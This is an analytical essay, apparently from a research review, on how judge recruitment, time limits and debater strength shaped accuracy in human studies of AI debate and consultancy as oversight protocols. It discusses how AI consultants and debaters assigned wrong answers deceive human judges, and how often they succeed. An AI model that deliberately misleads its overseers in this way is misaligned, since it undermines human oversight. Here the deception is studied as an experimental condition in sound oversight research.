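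Reserve judges can cause a similar problem. If consultancy loses more judges, it will get more reserves, and people who can step in at short notice may differ from the rest. The team can avoid this by assigning judges, including reserves, to a protocol only after they arrive, so that no-shows can't depend on the protocol.

Regular hours make it easier to keep people over several weeks. Michael and colleagues let participants log in whenever they liked, but asked debaters to work at set times each week so that they could answer each other quickly. This suited university employees whom the team could contact directly. Crowd workers in several time zones are harder to schedule, so a team using them may do better with debates prepared in advance that each judge can read alone.

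A button for leaving early could offer judges payment for the time they have already spent and ask for one last verdict, which they are free to refuse. A hurried verdict isn't as good as a considered one, but it lets the team keep that person in the comparison.

A trial session before assignment prevents more bias than any of these measures, because people who would have quit can leave before they belong to either group. It should include a short example of each protocol, since a practice debate won't show who would quit a consultancy. If the trial in the earlier example removed 60% of the people who would have quit at least one protocol, 85 of every 100 recruits would continue. With 85 people assigned to each protocol, 81 would finish a debate and 75 a consultancy. At the same accuracies as before, the Lee bounds would narrow from 4 and 24 points to about 6 and 14.

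The trial also gives judges practice and selects patient people, so the results will apply less well to overseers who are new to the work or easily bored. If the target overseers are annotators who can abandon a tedious task for a better-paid one, their tendency to quit affects how well a protocol would work. The team can then skip the trial and treat the share of judges who finish as a result, alongside their accuracy.

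## How the choice of judges changed results in debate and consultancy studies

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues showed crowd workers opposing arguments about hard reading questions and found that the arguments did not help them. Two years later, Khan and colleagues had hand-picked contractors read AI debates about questions from the same collection, and those judges chose the right answer 88% of the time. The studies also differed in their debaters and in the information and time they gave judges, so it is unclear how much the choice of judges contributed to the difference in results.

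Four studies asked judges to choose between two possible answers to questions from QuALITY, a collection of questions about long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. The last three rows of the table describe studies that used other questions.

| Study | Judges | How the team chose them | Time and access | Who argued | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | 194 MTurk workers | Short reading test, catch trials | 90 seconds with the story | People | Story alone about 67%, with quotations about 73%, with quotations and arguments about 71% |
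| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | 16 Upwork freelancers | Writing samples, best half in a pilot | Five minutes per judgment with the story | People | With quotations 74.8%, with quotations and arguments 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 19 university employees, 12 of them from a debate team | Direct hiring | No story, no time limit | People | Debate 84%, consultancy 74% |
| Michael and colleagues, AI debaters | Drawn from the same 19 | Direct hiring | No story, no time limit | GPT-4 | Debate 78%, consultancy 80% |
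| Khan and colleagues | 21 contractors | Agreement with other judges, quality of explanations | No story, three rounds | GPT-4-Turbo | Unaided 60%, debate 88%, consultancy 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 68 Prolific users | Views on COVID-19 | About 11 minutes per claim | GPT-4o | Debate 70.1%, consultancy 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 172 Prolific users | Beliefs about the topic, attention check | One session each | Claude Opus 4.5 | Debate 57.6%, consultancy 48.8% |
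| Recchia and colleagues | 192 Prolific users | Approval rate, comprehension questions | At least two minutes per question on average | One AI model | Unaided 55%, with the model 71% |

The single-turn figures are estimates that could be off by a percentage point or two, because Parrish and colleagues report accuracy separately for three kinds of question. In the two-turn study, judges could also abstain, and did so 7% to 8% of the time. When the team increased the reward for abstaining when unsure, judges abstained on a fifth to a quarter of questions, and the arguments still made no significant difference.

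In Khan and colleagues' main results, judges reached the correct verdict in 78% of consultancies and 88% of debates. This matches their count of wrong verdicts, which was 22% for consultancy and 12% for debate. The consultancy figure sometimes appears incorrectly as 76%.

### What changed along with the judges

Parrish and colleagues' judges could search the story, and they answered about 67% of questions correctly without other help. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues hid the story from their judges, who had to rely mostly on what the debaters told them. A judge who starts near 50% has more to gain from a debate than one who starts at 67%, and more reason to read it closely. Michael and colleagues say their accuracy figures aren't comparable with those of the earlier studies, mainly for this reason.

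The teams also compared debate with different baselines. In the single-turn study, quotations from the story raised accuracy by about 6 points, and adding arguments lowered it by 2 or 3. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments did not help. If they had compared judges who saw both with judges who saw only the story, they would have reported an improvement of 3 or 4 points.

Khan and colleagues' unaided judges saw neither quotations nor arguments, so the 28-point gain from debate includes the effect of both. The team tested the two separately with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Quotations alone gave much higher accuracy than quotations with arguments, and arguments alone gave lower accuracy, because a debater with the wrong answer could lie more easily. This result with a model judge agrees with the study that used people, although the two teams drew opposite conclusions about debate.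 Quotations are still partly a product of debate, since each side picks passages that support its own answer.

Part of the 28-point gain may also come from the choice of questions. Khan and colleagues measured debate accuracy on 47 questions and unaided accuracy on 24, in a separate experiment. An average over 24 questions can easily be several points too high or too low, but this can't explain most of the gain.

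The questions differed between studies too. Khan and colleagues kept only those that every reader without a time limit had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. In the two-turn study, several of the researchers who reread the arguments thought that some questions, such as those about a story's mood, were open to debate. No judge can reliably pick the "right" answer to such a question, so even perfect judges might have scored lower in that study. Michael and colleagues estimated that judges could answer at most about 92.5% of their own, stricter set of questions correctly.

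The time judges spent differed even more. Judges in the single-turn study typically took 57 seconds when they had arguments to read. Khan and colleagues' annotators spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgments, or at least nine minutes each on average. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn pilot, the better judges spent a median of 73 seconds on the first round of material, before they had seen any of the story, and a quarter of them took more than 101 seconds. Many people in the single-turn study therefore can't have both read the arguments carefully and checked them against the story. Raising the time limit from 60 to 120 seconds made almost no difference in that study's pilot, but 120 seconds may still have been too short.

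Michael and colleagues let judges decide when to stop, whereas Khan and colleagues ran every debate for three rounds. This difference could account for the entire gap in accuracy between 84% and 88%. Michael and colleagues' judges got about 24 of 154 human debates wrong, and had stopped after one round in about six of those. If a further round had corrected all six, their accuracy would have been 88%. It might not have, but changing the stopping rule would cost much less than recruiting a new group of judges.

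The debaters also improved. Khan and colleagues' system wrote 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that a model rated most persuasive. When the same team tried weaker debaters, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, people judged the debates less accurately than in any experiment with GPT-4 models. Among the GPT-4 experiments, accuracy ranged from 86% to 92% as the team changed the questions, prompts, word limits and selection of arguments. The pool of judges stayed much the same throughout, yet accuracy varied by more than the 4-point difference between this study and Michael and colleagues'.

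The effect of practice is harder to assess. Khan and colleagues collected 2,362 judgments in seven smaller experiments before the main one, or about 112 per judge if all 21 took part equally. Michael and colleagues' participants judged an average of eight human debates each. However, Khan and colleagues' judges were already scoring at least 86% on debates in the smaller experiments, so most of that practice probably added little. Michael and colleagues also told judges the right answer after every session, while Khan and colleagues stopped doing so after the initial training.

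The rise from about 71% to 88% cannot be attributed to the judges alone, because other conditions changed at the same time. The hidden story, the extra time and the stronger debaters would each probably have changed the result even if the same 194 crowd workers had judged everything.

### Similar material in front of different people

Two comparisons come closer to isolating the effect of the judges. The first is between Parrish and colleagues' single-turn and two-turn studies. The two-turn study took its questions, quotations and opening arguments from the single-turn study, and its judges gave a first verdict before they saw any counter-arguments. At that point, its 16 selected freelancers had read the same kind of material, by the same writers, as the 194 crowd workers in the single-turn study.

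If each abstention counts as half a correct answer, the average score for a coin flip, the freelancers score 78.8% with quotations and 76.2% with quotations and arguments. The crowd workers score about 73% and 71%. The freelancers were a more selected pool, but some of their 5- or 6-point advantage may come from having more than three times as long to decide or from a different mix of stories.

But the arguments were no more useful to the freelancers than to the crowd workers. Judges in both groups scored 2 or 3 points lower with arguments than without them, though in the two-turn study this difference could be due to chance. Changing the judges and the time limit together raised accuracy both with and without arguments, and the gap stayed about the same. This is the best evidence in these studies against the idea that debate failed in 2022 because the judges were crowd workers. It doesn't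 rule the idea out, because the freelancers could still look at the story, and the published statistical test implies that only about 13 of them contributed to every condition.

The other comparison involves AI debaters. Michael and colleagues used GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4, and their judges were right in 78% of its debates. Khan and colleagues used the same model in their first experiment, before they began selecting the most persuasive arguments, and their contractors scored at least 86%, which is 8 points higher or more.

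This gap is suggestive at most. With only 87 AI debates, Michael and colleagues' figure has a margin of error of about 9 points. The teams also wrote different prompts and selected their questions differently. If the gap is real, the contractors did better than a group made up largely of university debaters and AI researchers. Competitive debating experience therefore can't be necessary to judge well, and a reader who dismisses Michael and colleagues' 84% because the judges were an elite group has to explain why a less unusual group later did at least as well.

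The two teams also disagree about whether debate beats consultancy when an AI does the arguing. Khan and colleagues found that debate led by 10 points, while Michael and colleagues found that it trailed by 2. The better explanation is that the AI consultant in Michael and colleagues' study lied badly, which left little for a debate opponent to expose. Judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. The small samples also matter. The 2-point deficit has a margin of error of about 12 points either way, so it is compatible with a 10-point lead.

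### How much judges differ within one study

If people in the same pool differ greatly in skill, replacing a few of them could change a small study's result. Michael and colleagues report that their two best judges together judged 36 human debates and were right in all of them, and that every judge in the top half scored at least 90%.

Both facts need a comparison with luck. If every judge had the same 84% chance of being right, two people named in advance would get 36 out of 36 with a probability of

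$$0.84^{36} \approx 0.002$$

or about 0.2%. But nobody named these two in advance, and a perfect pair is easier to find when one can look through everyone's results. Suppose that eight or nine equally good people had judged 18 debates each, which would account for roughly all 154. The chance that at least two of them would have a perfect record is about 5%. The record of the top two is therefore moderate evidence that some judges really were better than others.

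The result for the top half is weaker evidence. If every judge were right 84% of the time and judged ten debates, about half would score at least 90% by luck. With 18 debates each, only about a fifth would, so the interpretation depends on how Michael and colleagues' debates were spread among the judges.

Parrish and colleagues also saw large differences between crowd workers. They suggest that some people were better at guessing which words to search for in the story, a skill that wouldn't help judges who can't see the story. This is another reason not to assume that a participant pool will perform as well in one study as it did in another.

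The accuracy of Khan and colleagues' 21 judges varied less in debate than in consultancy, and it varied most when the consultant was dishonest. Some of that extra variation arose because each judge saw only about 11 dishonest consultancies, compared with about 23 debates. If all judges were equally skilled, chance alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points in debate and about 14 in dishonest consultancy, assuming they judged two thirds of the dishonest consultancies correctly.

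Judges' skill probably matters too. In a debate, the opponent's job is to present evidence that a liar would hide, but in a consultancy the judge has to draw it out by asking the right questions. Failure to do so contributed to 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts that Khan and colleagues examined, and to 52% of those in Michael and colleagues' human consultancies. Of the 16 judges who replied to Khan and colleagues' survey, 12 said that debates were easier to judge than consultancies, and three said that the two were equally hard.

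If consultancy depends more than debate on the judge's skill, debate's lead over consultancy would be smaller with excellent questioners as judges than with passive readers. In Khan and colleagues' tests of language-model judges, however, debate's lead grew with the judge's ability. It is not yet clear whether recruiting better human judges would make debate look more or less useful compared with consultancy.

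Researchers can depend less on individual judges by combining verdicts. In Khan and colleagues' main experiment, several people judged each question under each protocol. Adding up their votes, weighted by confidence, raised debate accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This range is imprecise because each of the 47 questions is worth about 2 points. Still, the gain of at least 7 points is larger than the 1 to 3 points estimated earlier for keeping only the better half of a pool. Combining verdicts costs several times as much per question, so it suits important decisions better than large-scale training.

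### Language models as substitute judges

A model judge costs far less than a human one, never drops out, and can judge the same question again without remembering it. Khan and colleagues used both human and model judges, so their results show what a team would have concluded from the model alone.

| | People | GPT-4-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
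| Debate's lead over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |

The protocols ranked in the same order with human judges and with GPT-4-Turbo, so the team would have reached the right qualitative conclusion using the model alone. But debate's advantage over consultancy would have looked more than twice as large as it was with human judges. GPT-4-Turbo did little better than guessing when it had only one adviser, whereas people often realised that an adviser was lying.

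On the transcripts that people had judged, GPT-4-Turbo was also consistently overconfident, while people were underconfident in debates. Swapping the order of the two answers sometimes reversed the model's verdict, yet its confidence stayed above 98%. For a team that plans to accept confident verdicts and review the rest, the model's confidence would be a poor guide to how many human verdicts will need review.

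Majority voting among repeated GPT-4-Turbo judgments improved its accuracy by 4 points in debate but slightly reduced it in consultancy, whereas combining different people's votes helped under both protocols. This may be because people made different mistakes while the model tended to repeat its own. Repeated judgments from one model are therefore a poor substitute for the judgments of a varied group of people.

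People and models also seem to find different things persuasive. Khan and colleagues rated debaters by how often they won in front of model judges, and one setup of Claude 2.1 rated far above one of GPT-3.5, but the two gave very similar results with human judges. But GPT-4-Turbo and Parrish and colleagues' crowd workers both favoured longer arguments, the crowd workers by about 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words. The crowd workers also favoured answers with more quotations, by about 4 points per quotation when there were arguments to read.

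This difference also affects Khan and colleagues' human results. Their system chose the arguments that GPT-4-Turbo rated most persuasive, so human judges never faced lies selected to fool humans. A system optimised to persuade people might deceive them more often, but it might also produce better honest arguments, as happened when the team optimised for model judges. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

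Making a model imitate human judges isn't straightforward either. The team trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 569 examples from Michael and colleagues' human debates. Training it only to predict the right answer improved its accuracy, but training it to reproduce the judges' written reasoning made its accuracy worse.

All of these models date from 2023. A current model would surely score higher, but that would not make it a better substitute for people, because the aim is to predict what human judges would do, including their mistakes. Carro and colleagues' 2026 results showed that people and models can still respond differently to the same protocol. Newer models may also have memorized the stories, which are in the public domain, a problem Michael and colleagues warned of in 2023. GPT-4-Turbo's unaided score of 48% suggests that it wasn't yet relying on memory, but anyone who repeats the experiment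 with a newer model would need to check that model's unaided score.

Model judges are most useful for preparing a study. Khan and colleagues used them to compare 20 debaters and to find faults in their prompts before paying people to judge. Model judges can't establish how a group of people would perform, much less how two groups would differ.

### An experiment that would isolate the pool

None of the four QuALITY studies gave the same transcripts to two groups of people under the same conditions. Parrish and colleagues' two studies come closest, but both the judges and the time limit changed between them. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues' study can't show whether carefully selected contractors would have done better than its crowd workers.

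The missing experiment is simple to describe.

1. The team prepares one debate and one consultancy for each question and doesn't change them afterwards. Live conversations won't work, because every judge would ask different questions and so read a different transcript. Khan and colleagues solved this problem by letting GPT-4-Turbo question the consultant in advance. They also found that people judged finished debates as accurately as debates in which they could intervene, so little is lost.
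2. It recruits two pools, such as Prolific users who pass a light reading test and contractors selected by Khan and colleagues' method.
3. Within each pool, it randomly decides which judge sees which transcript, and nobody sees the same story twice.
4. Both pools get the same instructions, practice, feedback and time limit.

Let $A_{1D}$ and $A_{1C}$ be the first pool's accuracy in debate and consultancy, and $A_{2D}$ and $A_{2C}$ the second pool's. The effect of the pool on debate accuracy is

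$$A_{1D} - A_{2D}$$

and its effect on debate's lead over consultancy is

$$(A_{1D} - A_{1C}) - (A_{2D} - A_{2C})$$

The effect of judge choice on accuracy matters to a developer estimating how many mistakes a particular workforce will make, while a researcher who wants to know whether a published comparison would hold for other people will care about the effect on debate's lead over consultancy.

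The effect of the judge pool on debate's lead over consultancy is much harder to measure than its effect on debate accuracy. Detecting a difference between 88% and 80% in debate accuracy, at the usual 80% statistical power, takes about 325 independent judgments from each pool. Detecting a difference between a 10-point debate lead in one pool (88% against 78%) and a 5-point lead in the other (80% against 75%) takes nearly 2,000 judgments for each combination of pool and protocol, or about 7,800 in total. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgments in their entire project.

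Having each person judge more transcripts can't replace recruiting more people. Michael and colleagues' estimates imply that individual accuracy in human debates has a standard deviation of roughly 6 points. With ten judges in each pool, the difference in accuracy between pools would have a margin of error of more than 5 points, even if every judge read thousands of transcripts. With 50 in each pool, the margin could fall to a little over 2 points. Contractor firms usually supply tens of people, so recruiting enough judges may be the main practical obstacle.

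Paying every pool the same rate can also bias the comparison, because $20 an hour might be enough to get a crowd worker's best effort but too little to motivate a specialist. The team could pay each pool its normal rate and treat pay as one of the differences between them, since a developer who hired those people would also have to pay those rates.

Giving half of each pool 90 seconds and the other half ten minutes would show whether contractors are better judges or mainly make better use of extra time. Adding a third group of crowd workers who had passed the contractors' selection test would help separate the effect of the pool from the effect of screening. Both changes require more judges, so a team with a limited budget should probably begin with debate alone and measure only the difference in accuracy.

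A cheaper version could start from existing data. Parrish and colleagues published their arguments and the crowd workers' verdicts, so a team could show contractors the same material for 90 seconds and compare the results. The team could no longer recruit a new group from MTurk, and the new judges would have chatbots that the 2022 workers did not. The judges could also find the stories and published answers online, so the team would have to supervise the sessions.
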